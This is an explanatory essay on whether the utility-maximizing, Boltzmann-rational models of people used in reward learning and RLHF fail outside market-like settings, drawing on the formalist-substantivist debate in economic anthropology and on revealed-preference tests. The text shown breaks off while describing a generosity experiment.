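# Do utility-maximizing models of people in reward learning fail outside market-like settings?

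## What do reward-learning systems assume about people?

Reward learning is a family of artificial intelligence methods that use people's actions, comparisons or other feedback to infer a numerical measure of what those people want. Engineers use it when they cannot write down the goal, for instance when recommending driving routes or training the language models behind chatbots. Most of these methods use a model of human choice that is also used in economics. In that model, a person has a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, and more or less picks the option with the highest number.

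From the 1950s to the 1970s, economic anthropologists argued about whether the utility-maximizing model applies to societies in which goods move largely by gift, kinship and obligation. Formalists held that the theory of choice under scarcity applies to every society. Substantivists held that it fits market economies, and that other economies must be studied through their institutions. If the substantivists were right, a reward learner could fail in three ways wherever people deal with one another as kin, neighbours or friends. There may be no utility function that fits their behaviour. One may fit, but the data may not be enough to distinguish it from other functions that also fit. Or the learner may recover a function that fits everything it has observed but predicts badly in a new setting.

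### Planning run backwards

Reward learning reverses an older technique, reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The problem has a standard form, the Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state s, the program takes an action a, and the state changes, perhaps partly by chance. A reward function r(s, a) gives a number for taking that action in that state. The best policy, or rule for choosing actions, is the one that maximizes the expected value of

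r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

*Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) gives a toy example in which a taxi driver moves on a five-by-five grid. The state consists of the taxi's square, the passenger's location and the destination, which makes 500 possible states. The driver loses 1 point for each move and 10 for a failed attempt to pick up or drop off the passenger, and gains 20 for a delivery. A computer can use these numbers to work out the best route from any starting point.

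Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the rewards from the route. In Cundy and Filan's version, up to five squares carry no penalty for entering, as if traffic there were light or the driver enjoyed the street. The learner does not know which squares these are, so there are about 6.7 million candidate reward functions. If a driver keeps going out of the way to pass through a square, that is evidence that the square has no penalty. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, posed the general problem of finding a reward function from behaviour that is optimal for it.

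Some tasks don't require learning a reward from people. In chess, the reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. But *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot scrambling an egg, where there is no obvious way to define the reward as a function of the robot's sensors. The robot could copy a cook, but copying gives no guidance in a kitchen unlike the cook's, whereas the right reward function does. The robot also need not adopt the wants it infers. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) notes that a robot that learns from someone's mornings that they want coffee should fetch it for them rather than want coffee itself.

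Economists have worked on nearly the same problem since the 1980s under the name of dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare the two literatures and find that they use the same framework with different terms. Both assume that people maximize expected reward, and their standard versions give the same formula for the probability of a choice. Economists mostly want to predict the effects of untried policies. In one of Rawat and Rust's examples, researchers inferred Danish car buyers' preferences under a very high tax on new cars and then computed what would happen at other tax rates, although the tax had hardly varied. Machine-learning researchers mostly want a system that acts well. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google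 Maps trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24%. Because the two fields model choice in such similar ways, an objection to the economists' model usually applies to the reward learner's model too.

### The Boltzmann rule

People do not pick the best option every time, so reward learners need a rule that leaves room for other choices. The usual one, Boltzmann rationality, takes its name from a distribution in statistical mechanics:

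P(c) ∝ exp(β U(c))

Here c is one of the options and U(c) is its utility. The probability that the person chooses c is exp(β U(c)) divided by the sum of the same quantity over all the options. The parameter β controls how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 every option is equally likely, and as β increases without limit, the probability of choosing the best option approaches 1.

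Suppose a commuter can take a ferry, with utility 2, or a bus, with utility 1. If β is 1, the weights are e² ≈ 7.39 and e¹ ≈ 2.72, and the chance of taking the ferry is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. If β is 3, the weights are e⁶ ≈ 403 and e³ ≈ 20, and the chance rises to about 95%.

Machine learning researchers most often treat the mornings when the commuter took the bus as mistakes. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the rule for a person who is content, on average, with something within a given margin of the best; the wider the margin, the lower β. Economists, as Rawat and Rust explain, assume instead that the commuter always takes the better option, but that the analyst cannot see everything that makes it better, such as rain on the deck or a friend on the bus. The randomness then measures the analyst's ignorance. With suitable assumptions about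 the hidden factors, both interpretations yield exactly the same formula, so choice frequencies alone cannot show whether taking the bus was a mistake.

Developers of language models seldom watch people act. They show people two outputs and ask which is better, and they fit the answers with a rule that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a positive strength p, and the chance that a judge prefers item i to item j is

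P(i over j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which treats this as the standard basis for a reward model, replaces each strength by the exponential of a score, p = exp(r). The rule becomes

P(i over j) = exp(rᵢ) / (exp(rᵢ) + exp(rⱼ)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rᵢ − rⱼ)))

This is the Boltzmann rule for two options, with β set to 1. A reward model is a neural network trained to produce scores r that make the predicted probabilities match people's answers as closely as possible. Christiano and colleagues brought the method to deep reinforcement learning by having contractors compare pairs of video clips. Each clip lasted one to two seconds, and contractors took three to five seconds per pair. They liken the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the odds of a win.

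The rule also shows how little a choice reveals. Take the logarithm of the odds:

ln( P(ferry) / P(bus) ) = β × ( U(ferry) − U(bus) )

An observer who sees the ferry chosen on 73% of mornings learns that β times the utility gap equals 1. The gap could be 1 with β at 1, a third with β at 3, or 10 with β at 0.1. The choices therefore can't distinguish a commuter who cares a great deal but chooses carelessly from one who hardly cares but chooses carefully. Observing more mornings only makes the estimate of the product more precise. The choices don't reveal the level of utility either, since adding 100 to both utilities leaves the gap unchanged. By convention, analysts set β to 1 or rescale the results. Christiano and colleagues, for example, rescaled their learned rewards to have a mean of zero and a constant standard deviation.

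Choices can still reveal the ratios between utility differences if β stays the same across a person's choices. A utility gap twice as large then produces log-odds twice as large, whatever β is, so an analyst can estimate how many minutes of travel a commuter would trade for a euro. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel decisions, accepts such an estimate only if the analyst has fixed the scale and nothing left out of the model varies with time and cost. But β may differ between settings. Suppose someone takes the better offer 95% of the time in a shop and 73% of the time when dealing with a cousin. The offers may matter a third as much with the cousin, or they may matter just as much while β is a third as large. Deciding between these explanations requires evidence other than the choices themselves.

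### Four assumptions

A learner of this kind relies on four assumptions to turn a person's choices into a reward function that is useful in other settings: (1) the person's values lie on one complete scale; (2) the reward function stays the same across partners and situations; (3) the learner's set of options matches the set the person chose from; and (4) the person's errors are noise around the best option.

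Assumption 1, the single scale, follows from giving each outcome one number. Any two numbers can be compared, so the model assumes that a person either prefers one of two outcomes or finds them equally good. The usual smooth versions also treat goods as commensurable, meaning that enough of one makes up for the loss of another. The model cannot represent someone who is unable to compare two outcomes. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a person who can stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or emigrate to a country with material security but no political freedom. Such a person may rank neither option above the other and still not regard them as equal. Christiano and colleagues let their contractors mark two clips as impossible to compare but left those pairs out of the database, so the remaining data fitted the assumption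 partly because the procedure had removed the exceptions.

Assumption 2, that the reward function stays constant, makes the inference useful. The Danish forecasts were useful only if buyers' preferences under the high tax would stay the same under a lower one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues include the same assumption in their formal definition, which represents the person's wants as "static reward parameters".

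The assumption is weaker than it sounds, however, because the function may take the partner as an input. Driving someone to the airport can be worth 5 when the passenger is a brother and 1 when the passenger is a stranger, so long as the state records who is in the car. The function cannot account for differences that the state leaves out, such as past events. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that a reward for the present state and action cannot express the wish to keep a promise unless the state includes the promise. A modeller can add more partners and more history, but each addition multiplies the number of states and leaves fewer observations for learning about each one.

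Even with a full description of the state, a learner may settle on the wrong fixed reward function. Any reward function can be altered by adding a bonus for entering certain states and subtracting a matching amount for leaving them, adjusted for discounting. This does not change behaviour, so no number of observations from that environment can reveal the difference. Rawat and Rust show that the two functions can lead to different behaviour once the consequences of actions change, which is when someone would want to use the learned function.

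Reward models for chatbots rely on even more constancy, since they usually fit one score to the answers of many people. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the result depends on whom the developers sampled and how they fitted the model, so it reflects a particular way of combining people's preferences rather than a neutral "human preference".

Assumption 3, that the set of options is known, is a problem because a choice is evidence of a preference only relative to the options the person turned down. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, imagine a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheaper, fuller packet beside it. A learner that assumes the shopper considered both will conclude that this person likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer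 peanuts. In Cundy and Filan's example, a traveller chooses between walking and a taxi and never thinks of borrowing a friend's bicycle, which would have been faster. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* warns that an apparent taste for staying at home in travel surveys may be due to childcare or to transport that the person cannot use. The risk is lower with paired comparisons, where the researcher supplies both options, than with demonstrations, where the options are everything the person might have done. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a learner has to guess that set and may guess wrong.

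Assumption 4 is that people's mistakes follow the Boltzmann rule, becoming rarer as the stakes rise and depending only on utility. Raters departed slightly from this rule even in the film-clip experiments, where Christiano and colleagues allowed for a 10% chance of a random answer because people still make occasional errors however obvious the better clip is. Random errors are easy to allow for because they favor neither clip. Systematic departures are harder to handle, and psychologists have documented many, including the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. Some departures are deliberate. Someone who knows that a robot is watching may open a cupboard just to show where the spare coffee is, but standard IRL, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, does not allow for this kind of teaching. It would infer that the person wanted to open the cupboard for its own sake,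 and more demonstrations of the same kind would strengthen that inference.

The four assumptions do not include selfishness. A utility function ranks outcomes, and an outcome can include what happens to other people. In the formal definition of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the reward depends on the state of the world and the actions of both the human and the robot, with no term for the human's private gain. The ferry and bus calculation applies unchanged to a fisher who gets utility 2 from giving the catch to a neighbour and 1 from selling it. With β at 1, the fisher gives it away 73% of the time. So if people in some society are generous or ignore a profit, that alone is evidence against a selfish utility function but not against the general model. Evidence against the general model has to contradict one of the four assumptions, for example by showing that the fisher cannot rank the neighbour's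 need against the money, or that the fisher's giving depends on an old debt that nobody recorded.

### Why markets make the assumptions easier

A market-like setting has prices or known exchange rates, interchangeable partners, goods that can be traded off, and no obligation left after the exchange. Buying petrol at a motorway station comes close. The driver can see the price per litre, does not care who owns the pump, could have spent the money on something else, and owes nobody anything after paying. The economic historian Karl Polanyi argued that the theory of choice depends on roughly these conditions.

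Prices help most with the assumption of a single scale, because they put petrol, lunch and a hotel room into one unit, and shoppers are practised at giving up one for another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticize reward learning but accept it for narrow tasks and for contexts in which people are willing to make such trade-offs. Prices also make constancy easier to assume, because trading partners are interchangeable and debts end with the sale. The learner can leave the seller's identity and past favours out of the state and lose little, so a single reward function has a fair chance of carrying over from one petrol station to the next.

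Posted prices and stocked shelves also give an observer a good idea of the options, although the peanut example shows that the observer can still be wrong about them in a supermarket. The assumption that people's mistakes are random noise is the least well supported. A shopper who overpays every week has a chance to notice, and when buyer and seller have no obligations to each other, fewer hidden reasons push choices consistently in one direction. But shoppers are still biased towards avoiding losses.

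Few decisions fully meet the definition, and economists have always studied others as well. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) introduces the subject with shoppers redeeming coupons, workers choosing between job offers, and physicians deciding on treatments. Redeeming coupons is nearly market-like. A job offer comes with a wage, but also with a boss, colleagues, and a relationship that lasts for years. A physician has no price at which to exchange risk for benefit, and patients are not interchangeable. The same model of choice is used for all three. Settings are therefore market-like to different degrees, and only evidence can show whether the model gets worse as they become less so.

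### How widespread the model is

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review published in August 2026 by Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, tried to measure how far research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to human values, depends on this picture of people. The team began with four highly cited papers, including the study of film-clip comparisons, and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. They sorted these by citation count and dropped those that mention value alignment only in passing, which left 94. Two annotators from the team read each paper against a list of questions. By their count, 87% of the papers use utility maximization, openly or implicitly, 82% use preferences to represent values, and about 79% neither define nor describe what they mean by values. A separate review, *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025),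 also found that researchers use "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably.

The percentages are rougher than they look. The annotators agreed 84% of the time on utility maximization and 86% on preferences, but Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was only 0.365 and 0.467. Kappa runs low when most items belong in one category, as they do here. A version that corrects for this gives about 0.7 for both questions, which is good enough for the broad finding. Other answers are much less reliable. The review reports that 53% of the papers treat values as static, which would bear directly on assumption 2, but the annotators agreed on that question only 51% of the time. The review reports overall agreement of around 85% in its text, but the average across the fifteen questions in its table is about 70%.

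The sampling matters more, because three of the four starting papers present methods for training on human feedback, and papers that cite them were likely to use those methods. Smart and colleagues note that utility maximization is built into such training. Their 87% applies to a large and influential line of work up to 2024, but it is a poor guide to alignment research as a whole.

Smart and colleagues turn to anthropology for an alternative. They say it has perhaps the most theory and evidence on human values of any field, and that alignment research has ignored it. They take from economic anthropology the view that economic and moral notions of value are inseparable. They draw on Michael Chibnik's book on anthropology and choice and above all on David Graeber, who complained that economics combines a very simple model of human nature with mathematics that outsiders can hardly follow. Smart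 and colleagues think the complaint fits reward learning just as well. Part of their case does apply, because the single scale and unchanging values they criticize are assumptions 1 and 2 under other names. But they also write that economic theory takes people to be "entirely self-interested", which the reward learner's model does not require. Anthropologists have also never agreed on the theory of choice, and for some twenty years they argued over whether it applies outside markets.

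## What did formalists and substantivists disagree about?

Economics and anthropology both became academic disciplines between the 1870s and the 1940s. According to The Memory Bank's *A short history of economic anthropology*, economists in those years redefined their subject as the study of individual decisions in competitive markets. Many anthropologists, meanwhile, were working in places where such markets were rare. Bronislaw Malinowski, who described the economy of the Trobriand Islands off New Guinea in 1922, scorned economics so much that many colleagues concluded they had little to learn from it. Around 1940 Raymond Firth and Melville Herskovits tried to change their minds. Herskovits argued that "primitive" economies, as writers on both sides called them, differ from industrial ones in degree, not in kind.

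This account of the early years comes from Edward LeClair, a formalist, whose 1962 article appears in Spanish translation in Godelier's (1976) collection *Antropología y economía*. The substantivist side formed at Columbia University in New York, where Polanyi began teaching economic history in 1947. *Trade and Market in the Early Empires* (Polanyi, Arensberg and Pearson, 1957) contains the group's research and Polanyi's essay "The Economy as Instituted Process", which gave the controversy its terms.

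### Polanyi's two meanings of "economic"

Polanyi begins his essay by claiming that people use the word "economic" in two senses that have nothing in common. The substantive sense refers to making a living, or how people get food, shelter and other material things from nature and from one another. The formal sense refers to the logic of choosing how to divide limited means among competing ends. A philosopher can economize on assumptions without providing anyone with material things. Air is essential to everyone's livelihood, but normally nobody has to ration it. Polanyi also gives the example of a mother's devotion to her infant, which is vital but not usually scarce.

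On Polanyi's definition, formal economics applies only where there is too little of something to serve every purpose and the shortage forces a choice. A shortage forces a choice only if the means have more than one use and the person has at least two ends, ranked in order of preference. Polanyi insisted that whether these conditions hold is a question of fact. He also pointed out that people make choices when nothing is short, for example between right and wrong, or at a crossroads where both roads are equally good.

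Polanyi argued that the two senses coincide where supply and demand set a price for almost everything, including labour and land. People there need money to live and have to divide a limited amount of it among many uses, so making a living consists of the kind of choice that economists analyse. He thought this had happened in western Europe and North America, and only during the previous two centuries. Outside a system of price-making markets, he wrote, economic analysis "loses most of its relevance".

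Polanyi denied only that making a living always takes the form of economizing. He accepted that the rules of economizing are the same everywhere, and the book's introductory note allows that people without markets may economize on time or energy. His idea of rationality was broad. On his account, someone who wants to die and believes in black magic acts rationally by paying a witch doctor to arrange it.

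Polanyi said that where markets do not organize the economy, it is embedded in other institutions. A man may give food because of whom his sister married, or work a field because a temple holds the land. Explaining why goods move as they do then requires studying kinship, religion and government, since these determine who owes what to whom.

### Three patterns and a heap of grain

Polanyi described three ways societies organize the movement of goods. In reciprocity, goods pass between matching members of symmetrical groups. A Trobriand man, for example, supports his sister's household and, if he is married, receives support from his wife's brother rather than from his sister's husband. In redistribution, goods go to a centre and out again, as when a palace stores a harvest and later hands it out. In exchange, people trade at prices, and the trades organize a whole economy only if a system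 of markets connects them.

Polanyi expected to find more than one of the patterns in the same society, and he did not regard them as stages of history. He counted the wartime lend-lease programme, through which the United States supplied its allies, as reciprocity, and the Soviet Union as an extreme case of redistribution. His co-editor Conrad Arensberg added that reciprocity has fixed partners and redistribution has a fixed centre, but in a free market anyone can buy today and sell tomorrow, with whoever comes along. Interchangeable partners are one mark of a market-like setting.

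The most detailed example in the volume is Walter Neale's chapter on Indian villages, which draws on a British official's 1878 report from Gonda, a district in northern India. Through the year the blacksmith repaired ploughs, the herdsman watched the cows and the barber cut hair, all without being paid at the time. At harvest the villagers put each cultivator's grain in a separate heap on the common threshing floor and divided it in a fixed order. Everyone who had cut or threshed took a sixteenth of the rice. The carpenter, blacksmith, barber, washerman and watchman each took twelve measures for every four-bullock plough the cultivator owned, and six for every two-bullock plough. The cultivator and the raja, the local ruler, then split the remainder in half, and further shares came out of both halves. For example, the priest got a double handful from the raja's grain, and the village headman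 got a tenth of what was left.

Neale estimated that a formula for anyone's total share would run to several pages, but the villagers could divide the grain without one and without knowing the size of the harvest. To give a ploughman a seventh of the heap, they ladled out six measures for the cultivator and one for the ploughman until the grain was gone. The fixed amounts gave the village servants a minimum income in a bad year. No one bargained, and the shares had little to do with the value of the work. The barber's share, for example, depended on how many ploughs a customer owned. Neale classified the division of grain as redistribution and the services castes performed for one another as reciprocity.

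British administrators tried to understand the same system through market categories. For decades they debated whether the raja's share, which the East India Company had taken over, was a rent or a tax. They tried to calculate what the land was worth by subtracting the costs of farming from the value of the crop. But cultivators ate much of the crop, prices varied widely within an area, and farm labour had no standard wage. In the end officials found out what landowners were collecting from their tenants and charged them part of it. This is good evidence for Polanyi's limit on economic analysis, because the administrators needed quantities that only a market could have supplied.

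Neale's account is much weaker evidence about how villagers made decisions, because it relies on an official's description of the rules, which does not show how often people argued over a measure or held grain back. A reward learner could also go wrong here simply by treating each payment as a free choice. It would then conclude that men with more bullocks care more about haircuts. It would be mistaken about the options, since custom had already fixed the barber's share. The cultivator might still have had consistent preferences about everything that custom left open.

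### The formalist reply

George Dalton, one of Polanyi's leading followers, stated the substantivist position more sharply in 1961. He wrote that primitive economies differ in kind from industrial market economies, so economic theory gives no insight into them. In a market everyone has to sell something to live, which pushes people to pursue their own material gain. Dalton denied that scarcity and economizing matter everywhere. He thought material wants exceed the means of meeting them only in a society that values acquiring things above other goals and has institutions that make its members act accordingly.

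LeClair answered that Dalton was attacking a view economists no longer held, that people want only material things. George Stigler's 1946 textbook, for example, allowed for a person who maximizes religious piety or tries to improve his waistline. LeClair defined scarcity as having aspirations that exceed one's capacities, and he thought it was found almost everywhere because all human purposes compete for the same limited energy. A family with plenty of yams still cannot spend one afternoon both preparing a ritual and building a canoe. LeClair conceded that a society where scarcity was irrelevant might exist, but noted that Dalton had not named one.

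Robbins Burling, also writing in 1962, started from the economist Lionel Robbins's definition, published thirty years earlier, of economics as the study of behaviour as a relation between ends and scarce means that have alternative uses. Because this definition does not refer to money or material goods, Burling concluded that economizing is an aspect of all behaviour. For example, a woman has to divide her attention between her husband and her children and keep some for her own mother, and a political leader has a limited number of favours to hand out. Prestige is inherently scarce, because one person gains it only when another loses it. *The economists and the primitive societies* (Marchionatti, 2016) traces economists' later expansion into other social sciences largely to Lionel Robbins's definition.

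Polanyi's example of a mother is about devotion and Burling's is about attention, so the two are compatible even though they seem to contradict each other. A mother's devotion to one child need not run short when a second is born, but her hours in an evening do. The formalists therefore had a strong case about time. Burling also asserted that each person has a limited amount of love and admiration to distribute, which is much less obvious, and he offered little support for it.

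Burling's other criticism of Polanyi has held up better. He argued that the two senses of "economic" do not coincide even in a market society, because much of life there has no price. National income includes restaurant meals, paid work and radishes from a shop, but not dinners for friends, housework or radishes from the garden. If the theory of choice works only where there are prices, it must also fail in many homes in New York. On this view, the boundary that matters for reward learning is between priced and unpriced activities within every society, and even a learner trained entirely on Americans would regularly encounter both.

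Burling admitted that it says very little to claim that people maximize their satisfactions, and critics later used this admission to argue that no behaviour could prove the theory wrong. He also saw little prospect of measuring love or prestige, which have no prices. Reward learning can calculate scores without prices. For example, an engineer could ask a political leader to choose which ally to favour from each of several pairs, then use the choices to fit a score to each ally. Whether the scores would mean anything depends on the four assumptions.

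Scott Cook attacked the substantivists' motives as well as their arguments in a 1966 article, "The Obsolete 'Anti-Market' Mentality", whose title reverses Polanyi's "Our Obsolete Market Mentality". Cook thought that hostility to modern markets had led the substantivists to romanticize other societies, and that the economies their theory described were disappearing anyway. The first complaint does not show that their theory was wrong, because a writer who dislikes markets can still describe a village correctly. But Polanyi's group had itself found a case that did not fit a simple division between market and non-market peoples. One chapter of the 1957 volume describes the hill tribes of the Berber highlands in North Africa, whose markets, according to Polanyi and colleagues, may well have been free.

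In *Economic Man* (1974), the formalist Harold Schneider recommended microeconomics for analysing social transactions of all kinds. He argued that people maximize utility, which can include anything they value, not only money. *Formal Models and Formalist Economic Anthropology* (Plattner, 1974) quotes him as calling economic man "an abstraction from us and not the whole of any of us". Plattner was sympathetic to Schneider's work but unconvinced by the book. He complained that in most of its examples Schneider pointed out a resemblance to economics after the fact instead of testing a model on data, and that he never specified the conditions a situation must meet for the model to apply.

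### Three questions in one dispute

Formalists and substantivists disagreed about what "economic" means, how people choose, and how to explain an economy. Settling one of these questions often left the other two open.

The dispute over the word "economic" makes no difference to reward learning, because the Boltzmann rule gives the same probabilities whether or not anyone calls the options economic. Burling counted five definitions in use. Polanyi's substantive definition was based on the use of material means, and LeClair showed that it was hard to apply. Under that definition, a concert by the New York Philharmonic would count as economic because an orchestra needs instruments.

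Of the three issues, only how people choose bears directly on a learner's model of an individual. Polanyi and the formalists were closer on this issue than their tone suggests. Both accepted that people can economize without markets, and neither thought that rational people must be selfish or materialistic. Dalton disagreed with the formalists more, but much of the disagreement was about scarcity, which a reward learner does not need to assume. The Boltzmann rule works just as well at Polanyi's crossroads, where it gives each road a probability of one half. It can also represent a choice between right and wrong, as long as the person ranks one above the other.

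Polanyi's requirement that people's ends have an order is the harder problem. He thought someone would have to check whether ends are ordered, whereas the formalists mostly assumed it. Burling at least saw how much depended on this order. He borrowed an example from the linguist George Zipf, who imagined a prize for the submarine commander who sinks the most ships in the shortest time. If one commander sinks ten ships in a week and another sinks twelve in nine days, nobody can say who has won without a rule for trading ships against days. Burling reasoned that a person who pursues money, power and leisure likewise needs a common standard for comparing them. He inferred this single scale from the idea of maximizing, without showing that people have one.

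In his encyclopedia entry *Economic Anthropology*, Manning Nash dismissed the arguments over whether "primitives" are rational as "sham encounters or semantic confusions". He wanted researchers to find out which patterns of choice go with which social arrangements. In many of the societies he surveyed, for instance, anyone who does well has to give a large feast or lend to relatives. A reward learner that saw a farmer spend a good year's surplus on a feast might infer that the farmer loves feasts, when the farmer would rather have bought another ox. Research of the kind Nash proposed would not settle whether people maximize utility, but modellers could learn from it which obligations to include before trying to infer what anyone wants.

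The substantivists' best arguments were about how to explain an economy. Polanyi denied that institutions are simply the sum of individual acts. He wrote that even if people share food every day, this will not produce a redistributive economy unless there is already a centre with the authority to collect and allocate. Nor do acts of barter add up to a market system. He thought that other kinds of human behaviour, rather than mysterious outside forces, create the centre or the market and give it authority.

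If Polanyi was right about this, an accurate model of every cultivator in Gonda would still not explain why the village had a grain heap. But the failure of market economics to explain the heap would then be no evidence that the cultivators lacked utility functions. His claim matters to a reward learner mainly when the setting changes. Plattner noted that microeconomic models take things like the normal working day and the rate of interest as given, although the surrounding culture sets them. A learner can also take them as given as long as they don't change. If the village abolishes the barber's share, a model that treated the custom as a preference will predict that cultivators keep giving it to him.

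The formalists' evidence had a similar gap. The economist Benton Massell analysed Schneider's data from 29 homesteads of the Turu, who farm and herd in Tanzania. He estimated how much manure, labour and land each contributed to the grain harvest. Plattner reports that a shilling spent on cattle, which supply the manure, returned 0.155 shillings' worth of grain, and a shilling spent on labour returned 0.150. Labour here meant wives, whom men acquired in exchange for livestock. Economists expect returns to even out like this when people move their spending to wherever it earns most. But a shilling spent on land returned 1.95 shillings, and Massell thought this explained why men refused to sell land at the price fixed by custom.

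The close match between cattle and labour is uncertain because Massell's estimates for labour and land were too imprecise to rule out that either had no effect. He also warned that any rationality in the results belonged to the Turu as a group. They might have arrived at an efficient rate of exchange between cattle and wives through custom, without any individual working it out. So a formalist model can fit an economy fairly well without showing that the people in it choose as the model assumes.

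### How the dispute lapsed

Neither side won the debate, which Plattner was describing by 1974 as stuck in a "non-empirical mire". Younger anthropologists were losing interest in it, and many turned to Marxist questions, such as who controls labour and land and who lives off other people's work. Godelier, a Marxist, edited an anthology, first published in French in 1974, with one section on the formalists, one on the substantivists and another headed "Neo-evolutionism or Marxism?". In his preface he cited Marx's objection that the ordinary concepts of economics hide the exploitation of workers by the owners of capital. Feminist anthropologists soon raised questions about households and unpaid work.

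Economists paid little attention to the debate and kept extending their model. From the late 1950s Gary Becker applied it to a wide range of social behaviour outside the market, and in 2016 Marchionatti still objected that it distorted the study of hunter-gatherers. In the 1980s the sociologist Mark Granovetter revived Polanyi's idea of embeddedness and applied it to modern business. Meanwhile, researchers who could run experiments had largely taken over the study of how people choose.

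## Can any behaviour refute utility maximization?

The main logical complaint against the formalists, which Burling's admission had invited, was that their theory fits whatever people do. Plattner, reviewing Schneider's *Economic Man*, objected that "a theory that explains everything explains nothing". If a Trobriand farmer sells yams, he wanted money. If he gives them to his sister's household, he wanted prestige. If he leaves a heap to rot, he must have enjoyed owning a large heap. Formalists can always offer such an explanation without having to name anything the farmer could have done that would prove it wrong.

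Economists had noticed the problem long before. *Altruism and morality* (2025), an essay on the limits of utility maximization, quotes Paul Samuelson's 1937 remark that "all types of observable behavior might conceivably result from such an assumption". The essay distinguishes maximizing utility from maximizing a payoff, which is a measurable reward such as money. Picking $4 when $5 is on offer refutes payoff maximization. But a defender of utility maximization can reply that the person enjoys losing or likes to see others win, and nobody can show otherwise because nobody can observe utility. The theory could still be false, because people might not be maximizing anything, but no evidence would reveal it.

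Formalists replied that the general theory is only a framework, to which researchers add structure for each case. *Economics and the Theory of Games in Social Anthropology*, an essay from 1971, reports one version of this reply, in which economists supply the mathematics and anthropologists use their knowledge of a culture to specify what its members prefer. The added structure can yield testable predictions. Massell's model of grain farming among the Turu, for example, implied equal returns on every input, and this prediction failed for land. Massell blamed the customary land price. He may have been right, but he rescued the model by adding an assumption after seeing the result.

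*Altruism and morality* objects that all of Gary Becker's testable predictions came from assumptions he had added to utility maximization. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because Newton's second law also predicts nothing until someone specifies the forces. The formalist reply works when researchers commit to their added assumptions before they look at the data, but Plattner complained that Schneider seldom did.

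Elardo and Campbell (2006), in *Choice and the Substantivist/Formalist Debate*, reject the reply on different grounds. They argue that the mathematics of the standard model cannot accommodate the substantivists' criticisms, so any model modified to do so would no longer be the standard one. If they are right, the standard model is not empty, because it cannot accommodate everything. Critics therefore have to choose whether they are attacking this strict version, which can be wrong, or a loose version that fits any behaviour.

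### How choices can contradict each other

In 1938 Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, without reference to mental states. His approach leads to a strict version of utility maximization. If a shopper picks bundle A when the budget would also have paid for bundle B, then A is directly revealed preferred to B. If A is directly revealed preferred to B, and B to C, then A is indirectly revealed preferred to C, and the chain can be any length. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) requires that if A is revealed preferred to C, directly or indirectly, the shopper never picks C when A costs less than the budget.

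Sydney Afriat and Hal Varian showed that when people choose from budgets with fixed prices, their choices satisfy the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) if and only if some utility function in which more is better fits them. Without the requirement that more is better, a function that gives every bundle the same number would fit any choices.

The smallest violation that involves no direct contradiction between two choices takes three. Imagine a shopper who goes to market on three days with three coins each time:

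| Day | Basket of fish | Basket of yams | Length of cloth | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 coins | 2 coins | 4 coins | Fish |
| 2 | 4 coins | 3 coins | 2 coins | Yams |
| 3 | 2 coins | 4 coins | 3 coins | Cloth |

On day 1 the shopper buys fish although yams are cheaper, so fish must rank above yams. Day 2 puts yams above cloth, and day 3 puts cloth above fish. A utility function would have to satisfy

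U(fish) > U(yams) > U(cloth) > U(fish)

which is impossible, because no number is greater than itself.

People can get into such a cycle without being foolish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* describes someone comparing three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. This person prefers box 1 to box 2 for its red ball, box 2 to box 3 for its green ball, and box 3 to box 1 for its blue ball, and in each comparison finds the other two colours equally attractive. Each preference is reasonable, but together they leave no best box.

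A defender of utility maximization can explain away even a cycle of choices by redescribing the options. *Altruism and morality* considers a diner who orders steak one day and fish the next, perhaps after watching a television report about mad cow disease. Similarly, a defender could claim that fish on day 1 and fish on day 3 are different goods. But if the day always counts as part of the good, no two choices involve the same options, and no set of choices can be inconsistent. GARP therefore tests a utility function together with a description of the options, and it can refute utility maximization only if the researcher keeps to that description.

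Reward learning needs a version of the test that allows for mistakes, because the Boltzmann rule gives every choice some probability, so a single cycle could happen by chance. But the rule does constrain how often each choice is made. If someone picks A over B 73% of the time, and B over C 73% of the time, the log-odds are 1 in each case. With the same β throughout, the log-odds of A over C must be 2, so they should pick A over C 88% of the time. If they instead pick C over A in most of a long series of choices, no set of scores fits.

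### Consistent generosity

In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) used the axiom to test whether generous people behave as if they had a utility function. They recruited 176 students from economics courses and asked each to divide tokens with an anonymous partner. A token's value depended on who got it. In one problem, a student had 60 tokens, each worth one point if kept and two if passed on. Each point was worth ten cents. Most students faced eight such problems and 34 faced eleven, and the experimenters then paid out one problem chosen at random.

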